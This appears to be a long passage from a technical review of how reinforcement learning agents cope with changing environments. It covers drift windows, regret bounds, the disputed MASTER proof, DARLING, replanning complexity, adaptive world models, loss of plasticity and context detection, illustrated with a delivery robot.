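Under drift there is no changepoint at which to restart, and every past observation is a little out of date. The usual approach is to learn from only the most recent $r$ observations. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the error into two parts. The statistical error, from having few observations, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$. The drift error, from using old observations, grows in proportion to $r\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the most the distribution can change from one observation to the next. Their sum is smallest when $r$ is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$, which leaves an error proportional to $\Delta^{1/3}$. Earlier theorists had shown that no method can improve on that rate.

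Suppose the robot makes 1,000 moves a week, and wear in the polish raises its slip rate by one percentage point a week. While the rate is near 10%, the best memory is about 1,200 moves, or a little over a week, and the typical error is about one percentage point. If the polish wore eight times as fast, the best memory would shrink only to a quarter of that length, about 300 moves, and the error would double.

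This recipe requires the robot to know how fast the polish wears. Until recently, methods of this kind assumed that someone could supply an upper limit on the drift, an assumption Mazzetto and Upfal call unrealistic. Their algorithm needs no such limit and doesn't try to measure the drift. It starts with the latest observation and repeatedly doubles the window, each time comparing what it would learn from the last $r$ observations with what it would learn from the last $2r$. If the difference is small enough to be noise, the larger window is safe to use and the algorithm continues doubling. If the difference is too large, something in the older half has changed, and the algorithm stops at $r$.

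The same procedure also works for abrupt changes. Suppose the polish changed 1,000 moves ago. On average, the slip rate is 30% over the last 512 moves, 29.5% over the last 1,024, and 19.8% over the last 2,048. With a limit of four standard errors (the published limit is more cautious), the robot accepts the doubling to 1,024 moves and rejects the doubling to 2,048. It therefore uses the last 1,024 moves, of which only 24 are out of date. It has effectively restarted near the right moment without raising an alarm, and it keeps the older records in case a later comparison supports using them again.

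Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the error is within a constant factor of what the best window would have given, and that when there is no drift, not knowing this in advance adds almost no error. However, their constants are large, and the proof assumes that observations are independent. It also covers only prediction, and doesn't address estimates that become outdated because the robot has stopped using a route.

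### What the regret guarantees require

Theorists who study agents that act usually prove bounds on how regret grows with the number of steps $T$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to $T$, the agent keeps losing as much per step as it did at the start.

How fast regret must grow depends on how much the environment changes, which is measured in two standard ways. One is $L$, the number of periods in which the rules stay fixed. The other is the variation budget, also written $\Delta$ but now a total. It adds up, over the whole run, the largest change in any policy's expected reward at each step. If a new polish lowers the average reward of driving on the tiles from 0.9 to 0.7 per move, that uses 0.2 of the budget, whether the drop happens overnight or over a year.

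According to Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, the best achievable rate is the smaller of

$$\sqrt{LT} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T},$$

and no method can do better in the worst case, even one that knows $L$ and $\Delta$ in advance.

A rough argument gives both terms. An agent that learns a fixed environment well has a regret of about $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ steps. If it restarts at each change, it has $L$ stretches of about $T/L$ steps, each with a regret of about $\sqrt{T/L}$, for a total of about $\sqrt{LT}$. If the changes are gradual, it can instead restart every $B$ steps. Relearning then adds about $T/\sqrt{B}$ to the total regret, and acting on outdated knowledge adds at most about $B\Delta$. The two are equal when $B = (T/\Delta)^{2/3}$, and each is then $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.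 Since the drift per step is $\Delta/T$, this restart interval depends on drift through the same two-thirds power as the best length of memory.

Over a million steps divided into ten stretches in which the environment stays fixed, the first rate gives a regret of about 3,200. If the environment drifts at every step, $L$ equals $T$ and the first rate is useless, but with a variation budget of 1 the second gives about 11,000. No good rate exists for an environment that drifts at a steady speed forever, because its variation budget grows in proportion to $T$, and so must the regret.

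One method with such a guarantee is to restart every $B$ steps. Omar Besbes and colleagues used it in 2014 for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards and its choices don't change its situation. Choosing $B$ requires knowing the variation budget in advance. Another method is a sliding window, which drops the oldest observation as each new one arrives. Pratik Gajane and colleagues applied it to Markov decision processes in 2018, as did Wang Chi Cheung and colleagues in 2020. A related method keeps all the data but gives older data steadily less weight. A sliding window avoids the empty memory that follows each restart, but setting its length still requires knowing how much the environment will change.

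The practical weakness of all these methods is that they require knowing how often the environment will change. A delivery robot, for example, can't know how often the cleaners will change the polish next year. This is why a 2021 algorithm attracted so much attention when it was claimed to achieve the best rate without that knowledge.

### MASTER, and the dispute about it

Gerogiannis and colleagues describe how MASTER, an algorithm by Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo, runs copies on many different timescales of an existing learning algorithm built for fixed environments. In a block of 1,024 steps, for example, one copy is assigned the whole block. MASTER also divides the block into 16 intervals of 64 steps and starts a new copy at the beginning of each with a probability of about one in four. It does the same for the other power-of-two lengths, with higher probabilities for longer intervals.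 At any moment, the copy with the shortest interval in progress runs and the others are paused.

The short copies let MASTER find improvements. Each copy starts from scratch and explores again, so a delivery robot under its control would eventually try the neglected tiles. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the reward that the best policy can earn. MASTER restarts everything if a copy has earned clearly more than these estimates, which suggests that the environment has improved, or if the estimates stay clearly above what the agent earns, which suggests that the environment has got worse.

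The dispute is about the word "clearly". In a run of 100,000 steps, the published formulas require a gap of at least 34 for the first test and at least 11 for the second, even when averaged over the whole run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and neither test can fire. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the first test can't fire in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. The second test has a lower threshold, and by the same formulas it could fire from about 80 million steps. These figures are best cases, and for an actual bandit problem with two options, Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum at 143 billion steps. The delivery robot, at 1,000 moves a week, would need about 24,000 years to reach even 1.24 billion.

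They also ran MASTER on bandit problems with five options, in runs of 100,000 steps repeated 4,000 times. It didn't declare any changes in any setting, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarts at random with a 5% chance at each step. Methods that used a proper changepoint test did much better, but they also missed changes. With ten changes, some of them large, the best-known of these methods, GLR-klUCB, declared 8.3 on average. With 1,000 changes, it declared 137. On a harder problem, where the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.05 or less, it declared 1.2 changes out of ten.

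None of this contradicts Wei and Luo's theorem, which concerns how regret grows over very long runs. The growth rate can be right even if the guarantee is useless in practice, as it is here until $T$ reaches at least 400 trillion, because the guaranteed regret is larger than $T$, the most any agent could lose. But in April 2026 the same critics, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), reported in *DARLING* an error in the proof that they believe nobody can repair. MASTER tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to start each copy. They say one step of the proof assumes that a certain event has occurred, which changes the odds of those tosses, but still uses the original odds. The regret bound depends on that step. (Similarly, if at least one of two fair coins has landed heads, the chance that the first one did is two thirds, not a half.)

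If they are right, MASTER's rate is unproven, though it could still be correct. Wei and Luo do not seem to have published a reply, and the later papers that repeat the criticism also come from their critics' research group, so the criticism has not been independently checked.

### Restarts triggered by a direct test

The critics' alternative method is also called DARLING. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm and occasionally interrupts it with an episode of random actions. It records the rewards and next states from these episodes separately for each combination of state, action and step, and runs a changepoint test on each record. If any test detects a change, DARLING resets the learner and all the records. The learner is model-free, but the tests check the dynamics and rewards directly for changes, whereas MASTER infers changes when the learner collects an unexpected amount of reward.

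Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING attains the best possible rate. Their comparison with earlier methods for Markov decision processes, reduced to the number of changes $N$ and the number of episodes $T$, looks like this:

| Method | What it does with old data | Must it know the amount of change? | Growth of regret | For $N = 10$, $T$ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | Discards it on a schedule | Yes | $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 22,000 |
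| Double-Restart Q-UCB | Discards it on a schedule | No | $N^{1/3}T^{2/3} + T^{3/4}$ | 53,000 |
| OPT-WLSVI | Gives it less weight | Yes | $N^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 56,000 |
| MASTER | Discards it when a test fires | No | $\sqrt{NT}$ (proof disputed) | 3,200 |
| DARLING | Discards it when a test fires | No | $\sqrt{NT}$ | 3,200 |

The last column compares only growth. The actual figures also depend on constants and the size of the environment. OPT-WLSVI is for a different class of problems, in which the number of states can be infinite.

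The "No" for DARLING depends on a proof that assumes that changes are far enough apart to collect the data the tests need, and that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability. The second condition can be hard to meet. For example, a robot that acts at random in a long corridor will rarely get to the far end.

Random episodes may also be too rare to detect a change. Suppose the delivery robot has 20 squares, two directions and at most 30 moves per delivery, and makes 50,000 deliveries. By the published formula, it would make about one random delivery in every 1,500 before its first restart, or 33 in all. No single record could hold more than 33 observations, but CUSUM needs 45 to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, even when it is given the new rate in advance. The robot would probably finish all 50,000 deliveries without detecting the new polish.

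In simulations with ten environments and 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than every rival, even with 659 changes, or one every 76 episodes on average. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of these tests violate the assumptions of their proof. With changes so frequent and random episodes so rare, it is hard to see how prompt detection could explain the advantage, and some of it may come from the underlying learning algorithm.

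*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares restarting with giving old data less weight, using a companion method for bandit problems. The paper tests this method under continuous drift, which the method was not designed for, with the hidden parameters moving by a small random amount at every step. The rival, WeightUCB, gradually forgets old data and was given the exact amount the environment would vary in each run.

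When the drift was slowest, WeightUCB had 7.3 times as much regret as the restarting method in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. As the drift got faster, WeightUCB did better than the restarting method in two of the three types and came within 3 to 4% of it in the third. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that slow drift is hard to distinguish from no change over the data the agent is using, so an agent that keeps everything and restarts occasionally loses little. Under fast drift, the estimates become inaccurate before any test can justify a restart. This agrees with the slip-rate calculation, where an old estimate was worth 264 moves after a small change and five after a large one. The comparison covers only WeightUCB and one kind of drift, and it comes from the developers of the restarting method.

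### The cost of working out a new plan

Regret depends on how much experience the agent needs and doesn't account for computation. If somebody tells the robot the new slip rate, it needs no new data, but it still has to work out which route is now best. With 20 squares, this takes almost no time. With billions of states, it can take much longer, because the value of each state depends on the states it leads to, so one corrected number can affect the best action almost everywhere.

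Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asked whether an algorithm could avoid most of that work. In their setting, the agent has already solved a Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. The process then changes repeatedly. Each change affects one action in one state, and shifts probability from one possible next state to another. After every change, the algorithm must estimate the best total reward available from the starting state.

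They prove that no algorithm can do this in an average time per change that grows substantially more slowly than $S \times A \times H$, the number of entries in the table. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the table has a million entries. The result holds even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best total reward ever reaches $H/4$ or always stays below $H/100$.

The proof relies on an unproven assumption, the strong exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of finding values for $n$ true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It holds that no algorithm stays substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ combinations as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows. Most complexity theorists accept it, but it is a stronger claim than the conjecture that P differs from NP, so it could be false even if that conjecture is true.

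Papadimitriou and Peng link the two problems with a puzzle about sets. Given two large collections of sets, the task is to find out whether any set in the second fits entirely inside a set in the first. Under the hypothesis, this takes nearly as long as checking every pair. They build a decision process in which each set in the first collection corresponds to an action, then represent the sets in the second collection one at a time by changing a few transitions. The best total reward is high exactly when the set currently represented fits inside a set in the first collection. If an algorithm could update that reward quickly after each change, it would solve the puzzle faster than is possible under the hypothesis.

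This is a worst-case result about the average over a long sequence of changes, so many individual changes may take little computation, and a corridor robot is not a worst case. The theorem shows that it is hard to keep even a single number up to date, without requiring the agent to write out its new policy for every state, which would obviously take long if most of the policy changed.

If the only changes are new actions, the work no longer grows with the number of states. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per new action is proportional to $H^5/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the total reward. A new action can't make the best plan worse, so the value of each state can only rise. The algorithm ignores increases smaller than $\varepsilon/4H$ and passes on the larger ones. Since no value can exceed $H$, the algorithm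 raises each one at most $4H^2/\varepsilon$ times. This argument fails when existing actions can change, because values can then go up and down without limit. The speedup also depends on accepting an approximate answer, because keeping the value almost exact again takes an average time per new action that grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions added.

Sutton's two mazes show that the difficulty of discovering a change can be very different from the difficulty of replanning for it. When a shortcut opens, the agent in effect gains a new action, which takes little computation to include in the plan but which the agent may never discover. A barrier across the usual path changes the outcome of an existing action. The agent discovers this at once, but in a large enough problem it may have to recompute nearly the whole plan.

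Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem is about restarting the computation, so it doesn't justify discarding data. They conclude that "restarting may be preferable to updating", and Gerogiannis and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on methods that restart. The robot can correct one slip rate, keep the rest of its map, and plan again from scratch with the corrected table. This requires the full computation but almost no new experience, which is usually a good trade-off for a machine that can calculate much faster than it can drive.

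The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are stored as a table. Papadimitriou and Peng expect a similar result for agents that approximate their values with a function, such as a neural network, but they do not prove it.

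## What should a neural world model discard after a change?

A robot that stores its model in a table can correct the slip rate for the tiles without changing the rest of its map. A neural world model has no separate entry for the tiles, because the same weights help predict every part of the building. Training them on the new floor can also change the predictions for the basement. Dreamer guards against this by training on old records from its replay buffer along with new ones, but after a change of polish, some of the old records no longer match the floor.

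The agent can delete old records, reset some of its weights, or keep everything and continue training. The best choice depends partly on whether the problem is in the data or in the network.

### A test with one changed reward

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test of whether an agent can correct one part of its model and still use the rest. They called it Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, and based it on experiments in which neuroscientists look for planning in people and animals. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, which I'll call red and green here only by colour: the agent earns 4 points for reaching the red goal, 2 for the green goal and nothing anywhere else. Around the red goal is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

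1. The agent trains across the whole environment until it has learned it thoroughly. From most places, it learns to head for the red goal.
2. The reward at the red goal drops from 4 to 1, and nobody tells the agent. It now starts every episode inside the zone around that goal, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent starts all over the environment again, with the new reward still in force.

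An agent with a good model should head for the green goal as soon as phase 3 begins. It learned in phase 1 how to reach the green goal and that it is worth 2, and in phase 2 that the red goal is worth 1. A model-free agent can't combine these facts, so it has to learn the new route by trying it.

In phase 3, the experimenters pause the training at intervals and run the agent from the middle of the environment. If $f_i$ is the fraction of runs in test $i$ that reach the green goal in time, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests, the score is

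$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta.$$

Unlike ordinary regret, which counts lost reward, this measure counts training steps. On a 25-by-4 grid, an agent that kept its model in a table and replanned fully at every step scored zero, even when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, needed about 14,900 steps.

They then tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that had achieved the best results on Atari games by searching ahead in a learned model. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must climb a hill. An ideal planner would have scored zero on this simple task. Sarsa scored 7,300 steps and MuZero, with its best settings, 2,240, so MuZero got some use out of its model but was far from ideal. PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, couldn't solve the task even without a change, so it received no score.

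Almost any learner improves in phase 3 because it sees the whole environment again, so Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, score the agent during phase 2 instead. Their test runs can start anywhere in the environment, and an agent passes if its reward is close to the best possible.

Small differences in design can decide whether an agent passes. Wan and colleagues compared three agents that keep their models in tables and learn the original task about equally fast. The only one that passed predicts one step ahead and, after each move, recalculates the value of a randomly chosen square. Another agent is identical except that it recalculates only the value of the square it is on, so in phase 2 it never updates its plans for the rest of the grid. MuZero has a similar limitation, which Wan and colleagues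 believe partly explains its poor score.

The remaining agent predicts two steps ahead. Where it will be in two steps depends on what it does in between, so its predictions for the rest of the grid are based on it continuing to head for the red goal. Both agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa kept going to the red goal and collected 1 point.

### Old data mislead, but deleting them causes forgetting

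Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-joint arm that has to move its tip to one of two targets and hold it there. The agents see the arm from above in small images. One version of each agent kept all its records from phase 1, and the other emptied its buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. None of the four versions adapted to the new reward.

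With the full buffer, DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at the red target because it was still training on records from before the drop. With the emptied buffer, it predicted that reward correctly but mispredicted the rewards everywhere else. This second failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network training on new data loses what it had learned about anything the new data leave out.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in DreamerV2. With a large replay buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the red target, halfway between the old value and the new one. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 but completely forgot the reward at the green target.

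A buffer of intermediate size doesn't solve the problem. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tried several sizes in a small grid world, and agents with buffers of 900,000 and 1.8 million records came close to the best possible reward early in phase 2, then got worse. They attribute the decline to the deletion of phase 1 records, but the larger buffer could hold every record in the experiment, so it never deleted any. By the end, phase 1 records made up only a sixth of the total, and a network that trains on random samples may learn too little from records that have become rare.

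Wan and colleagues avoided the dilemma only by giving up the neural network. They described each state with a long list of on-off features, only a few of which are on at once, so correcting the model in one place has little effect elsewhere. A modified version of Dyna with this kind of model passed the test in Mountain Car, while a neural version failed with every buffer size they tried.

The danger of forgetting probably depends on how long the agent trains on a narrow set of data. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a world model that adapts during use by taking one small training step on its last five transitions each time it replans. In a pushing task, it succeeded in 81% to 87% of attempts with a shape it had trained on and 35% to 44% with a new one, depending on the design of the buffer. Every version, including one with no buffer, did much better than a frozen model. This small amount of training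 may not change the weights enough to erase much, whereas phase 2 of the neural LoCA experiments lasts at least 200,000 steps.

LoCA is also a narrow test. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) treats the failures on LoCA as evidence that an agent can learn a model and plan with it but be unable to revise it selectively. But an agent that passes LoCA has only revised one reward, in an environment that resets after every episode, and may still be unable to revise its model in general.

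### Deleting only the records near the change

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed local forgetting (LoFo), in which a buffer deletes an old record only when a new one arrives from nearly the same place. If a spill makes one stretch of corridor slippery, the delivery robot would gradually replace its records of that stretch and keep those of the basement.

The agent first has to learn which states are close together, which is not obvious from camera images. It moves at random for a while and trains a network to convert each state into a short list of numbers. The training makes the lists similar for states one action apart and different for other states. After that, when a new record arrives, the agent looks for stored records whose numbers are within a set distance of the new record's. If the number of these nearby records has reached the limit, the agent deletes the oldest of them.

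Dreamer needs an extra step because it trains on sequences, and deleting single records would leave gaps in them. The agent therefore keeps the sequence but blanks out the outdated reward and ignores it in training.

With local forgetting, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all came close to the best possible reward in phase 2. DreamerV2's prediction for the red target settled at about 1, and the model retained what it had learned about the green target. In Mountain Car, the local-forgetting buffer held only about 30,000 records at the end, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

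This method doesn't need a change detector because it constantly replaces old records, but it also discards records that are still accurate. In Mountain Car, the limit was one record per neighbourhood. That can be enough where an action always has the same result, but a delivery robot with one record per place would base its predictions for each stretch of floor on its latest move there. To estimate how often it slips, it would need to keep more records per place, and outdated records would then remain for longer after a change.

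Local forgetting also leaves outdated records of places the agent hasn't revisited. If the cleaners change the polish throughout the building, the robot's old records of every corridor it hasn't returned to stay in the buffer and continue to distort the model's predictions.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that an agent can explore by moving at random. Changes in the dynamics would be harder to handle because they can alter the distances. For example, locking a door can put two neighbouring rooms far apart, so the agent would have to keep retraining the network that measures distance.

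### Separate models for separate places

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the model as well as the buffer. Their agent explores at random, groups states with similar rewards, and uses a clustering algorithm to choose the number of groups. In the LoCA tests, the algorithm always found three groups: the red goal, the green goal and everywhere else.

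Each group has its own model and its own store of records. The agent trains on equal numbers of records from each store so that common experiences don't outweigh rare ones. A classifier detects rewards that don't fit the agent's past experience. When the red goal's reward drops from 4 to 1, the agent empties the store for that goal and retrains only the corresponding model.

Three models took three times as much memory and computing time as one, so Alver and colleagues built a version with a single network that has three separate output sections for the reward. After a change, the agent freezes the whole network except the section that needs correcting. This version used about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent.

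When Alver and colleagues added both versions to Dyna, each adapted much faster than local forgetting. The version that needs less computation also did so in PlaNet and Dreamer. But grouping states by reward suits this test unusually well, because only the reward at one goal changes. The delivery robot receives −1 for every move on any surface, so the same procedure would give it no basis for separating the tiles from the carpet.

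Alver and colleagues report a similar pattern of results in a harder version of the test, where the zone around the red goal also becomes slippery. This is weak evidence that the method can handle changes in the dynamics. One version of the method freezes the part of the network that predicts movement, so it can't have learned about the slipperiness. It could still succeed, because an agent that can't leave the zone has little choice but to go to the red goal, whether it slips or not.

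### Rules that the agent can edit one at a time

A model made of written rules allows smaller corrections. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, built WorldCloner, which combines a neural policy with a list of rules that it learns for itself. Each rule consists of conditions, an action and an effect. For example, a rule might state that in columns 2 to 6, facing right, the action "forward" moves the agent one column to the right. After each move, WorldCloner compares the result with its rules:

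- If a rule predicted the result, the list stays as it is.
- If a known effect occurs outside the range of its rule, WorldCloner widens the range.
- If a rule applies but the effect is different, WorldCloner splits the range to leave out the exception and writes a new rule for it.
- If no rule fits, WorldCloner writes one that covers only the state it has just seen.

WorldCloner can correct its model after a single observation. When a yellow key stops opening a door, it deletes the rule that predicted the door would open and records that nothing happens. To avoid overreacting, it starts learning again only after repeated failures, such as two violations of the same rule in a row.

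Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2 and with PPO, a common model-free method, in NovGrid's grid worlds. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed after a change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 980,000 | 530,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | 83,000 | Never adapted | 139,000 |
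| Lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 1,070,000 | 1,050,000 | 2,080,000 |

WorldCloner could correct its model after a few failures at the door, but it needed almost a million steps to recover, nearly twice as many as DreamerV2. After deleting the rule about the yellow key, the agent still had to discover by exploring that the blue key now worked, and its neural policy then had to learn a new route. WorldCloner trains this policy on 60% real and 40% imagined experience. When the imagined proportion was higher, it didn't fully recover.

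DreamerV2 failed to discover that the lava had become safe, much as the ordinary Dyna agent missed the shortcut in Sutton's maze. It kept avoiding the lava, so it never collected the experience that would have corrected its model, even though Balloch and colleagues trained it for 2.5 million steps after the change. The other two agents found the shortcut across the lava because their behaviour varied slightly, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react.

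WorldCloner's clearest advantage was that it needed less computation, with 1.6 million policy updates after the change of key compared with DreamerV2's 382 million. However, Balloch and colleagues gave WorldCloner's rule learner the type, colour and position of each object, so it didn't have to extract them from an image. Balloch's later dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, applies selective correction to neural models. It ties their internal representations to concepts that people can interpret, so that an agent can preserve those that haven't changed.

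### Carry on, delete data or reset the model

Local methods help less when the change affects nearly everything, as in Yang's test with doubled gravity, where DreamerV3 controlled the walker using readings from its body instead of camera images. Yang trained DreamerV3 for 150,000 frames, saved it with its replay buffer, and ran copies that responded to the change in three ways.

One copy kept training with its full buffer. Another cut its buffer from about 150,000 records to the latest 10,000, so within about 10,000 frames it was training only on experience from after the change. In the last copy, Yang reset only the predictor. This partial restart, described earlier, imitates systems that start a new model for each new set of conditions. Yang then repeated the experiment with motor strength halved instead of gravity doubled. The table gives the average reward per episode.

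| Change | Frames since the change | Carry on | Delete old data | Reset the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motors at half strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The agent that carried on showed no sign of recovery. By the end, it had about 150,000 old records and at most 90,000 new ones. Yang describes it as permanently held back, but the experiment was too short to show that.

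Deleting old data gave the best average in every row. It beat the reset by a large margin in the first 30,000 frames, when the new predictor was still learning how the body moves, and it was ahead in all three runs for both changes. Later the lead almost disappeared. With weakened motors, it was 56, 23 and 2 points in the three runs, and Yang treats the later results as a tie.

The ranking changed when Yang increased gravity by only 50%. The agent that carried on recovered to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent that deleted old data reached only about 716. This fits the break-even calculation for the slip rate, in which old data are worth more after a small change. So an agent shouldn't delete its old data every time a detector signals a change. Yang suggests deleting more data after larger changes, but hasn't tested this.

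These results come from one author and one walking task. All the runs started from the same saved agent, so they show how much results vary by chance after the change, but not how much they would vary between separately trained agents. Yang chose when to trigger the responses in the main comparison, but in a separate test with doubled gravity, a CUSUM detector triggered the deletion. It raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarms in three runs, and the agent recovered just as well.

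Even the best agents earned only about half as much reward under doubled gravity as before the change. The experiment didn't include an agent trained from scratch under doubled gravity, so it's impossible to tell whether these agents were close to the best possible reward or whether their old encoder and policy were limiting them.

Deleting old data is also risky because the old conditions may return. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this risk by comparing permanent changes with recurring ones.

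### When the network has lost its ability to learn

Outdated data alone is little reason to reset a network's weights. If a model wrongly predicts a 10% slip rate on the new floor, enough new data should correct it. A stronger reason to reset is what researchers call loss of plasticity, when a network comes to learn less from the same data than a fresh network would.

In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found a related effect in image classifiers. Networks trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it fitted the training images as well as networks trained on the full dataset from the start, but they were less accurate on new images. The early data contained no outdated information, so the disadvantage came from the weights that early training had produced.

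In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a "primacy bias" in reinforcement learning, in which an agent can fit its first experiences so closely that it learns poorly from later ones. They found that periodically resetting part of the agent's networks helped. They kept the replay buffer, so the reset layers could quickly relearn from it. Yang's most successful agent kept its weights and deleted its data instead. The two findings are compatible because Nikishin and colleagues worked with environments that didn't change, so old records remained correct.

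Loss of plasticity can also build up over a long series of tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than shallow networks. They prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units. If the same happens in world models, a robot that has adapted to hundreds of changes is at greater risk of learning poorly than one facing its first change.

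One possible mechanism involves units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If training shifts the weights so far that the input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect the network's error. Ordinary training then has no signal for changing them. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) describes two remedies from earlier work: resetting these dormant units, and shrinking or slightly randomising the weights before a new task.

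Dormant units only partly explain loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other causes, including weaker signals through the network and an error that is too sensitive to changes in the weights. It also distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new training data from those that, like Ash and Adams's classifiers, fit the data but generalise poorly. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many measurements correlate with loss of plasticity, but researchers haven't clearly identified its causes. They study how the randomness of an agent's actions affects loss of plasticity in PPO, which has no world model.

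Direct evidence from agents that learn a model is limited. *Plasticine* (2025), a toolkit for studying plasticity loss, starts from the claim that this loss increases in proportion to how much the environment changes. If so, it would be especially important after a large change, but the toolkit's standard Atari test has no explicit changes of task. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an agent that learns to predict rewards it can't always observe. In one environment, the agent's performance declined after about 6 million steps. The paper's hypothesis, supported by preliminary evidence, is that plasticity loss caused the decline.

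A direct test is to train the old network and a fresh one on the same new records. If the old network does as well as the fresh one, the outdated data were the problem, but if it does worse, the old weights are at least part of the problem.

Yang's experiment comes close to this test. In the later period under doubled gravity, the old predictor reached a reward of 256 with old and new data and 459 with new data only. The fresh predictor reached 441. Yang's description is ambiguous about which data the fresh predictor used, though most of it implies that the old buffer was kept. If so, resetting the weights raised the reward from 256 to 441 without removing outdated data, which would suggest that the old weights were part of the problem.

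But Yang also writes that the agent with the reset and the agent that deleted its data differ only in whether they discard the learned dynamics, which would mean both deleted their old records. In that case, the old predictor learned from the new data about as well as a fresh one, and there's no sign that it had lost plasticity. Either way, one of the four combinations of old or fresh weights with full or reduced data is missing, and running it would help separate the two explanations.

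## Can an agent keep several models and choose among them?

Deleting old records helped Yang's walking robot because gravity never returned to its old value. If the cleaners alternate between a winter polish and a summer one, the delivery robot could instead store a model of the floor under each polish and avoid relearning it.

The number of moves a robot saves by recognising a context depends on how many slip rates it would otherwise have to relearn. As calculated earlier, it takes 84 moves to estimate a slip rate of 30% to within about five percentage points. If the building has 100 stretches of floor and the polish behaves differently on each, relearning them all takes about 8,400 moves. A robot that has stored a model for each of the two polishes only has to work out which one is on the floor. If a typical stretch slips on 10% of moves with one polish and 30% with the other, about 45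 moves anywhere in the building are enough to identify the polish, and the stored model then provides all 100 slip rates. If there were only one slip rate to learn, recognising the polish would save 39 moves.

### Scoring every stored model

An early method of this kind is RLCD, short for "reinforcement learning with context detection", which da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, introduced for environments small enough to store in tables. The agent starts with one model and repeats three steps:

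1. After each move, it updates an error score for every stored model, based on how well that model predicts the observed transitions and rewards.
2. It makes the model with the lowest error the active one, and uses it to choose actions.
3. If every model's error is above a threshold, it creates a new model and makes that one active.

The agent doesn't need to know in advance how many contexts there are or what order they will come in, but it has to store a full set of transition probabilities for each context. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that could be a billion numbers per context. Padakandla describes the method as highly memory-intensive.

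As with the change detectors described earlier, the threshold is difficult to set. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019) ran RLCD in a small random environment that changed once, so two models would have been enough. RLCD created more than four, as did a later version by Emmanuel Hadoux and colleagues that replaces the error score with CUSUM. RLCD collected a total reward of 91 over 2,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning, a model-free method, collected 287. Padakandla and colleagues developed a rival method, however, and they don't report how carefully they tuned RLCD's threshold.

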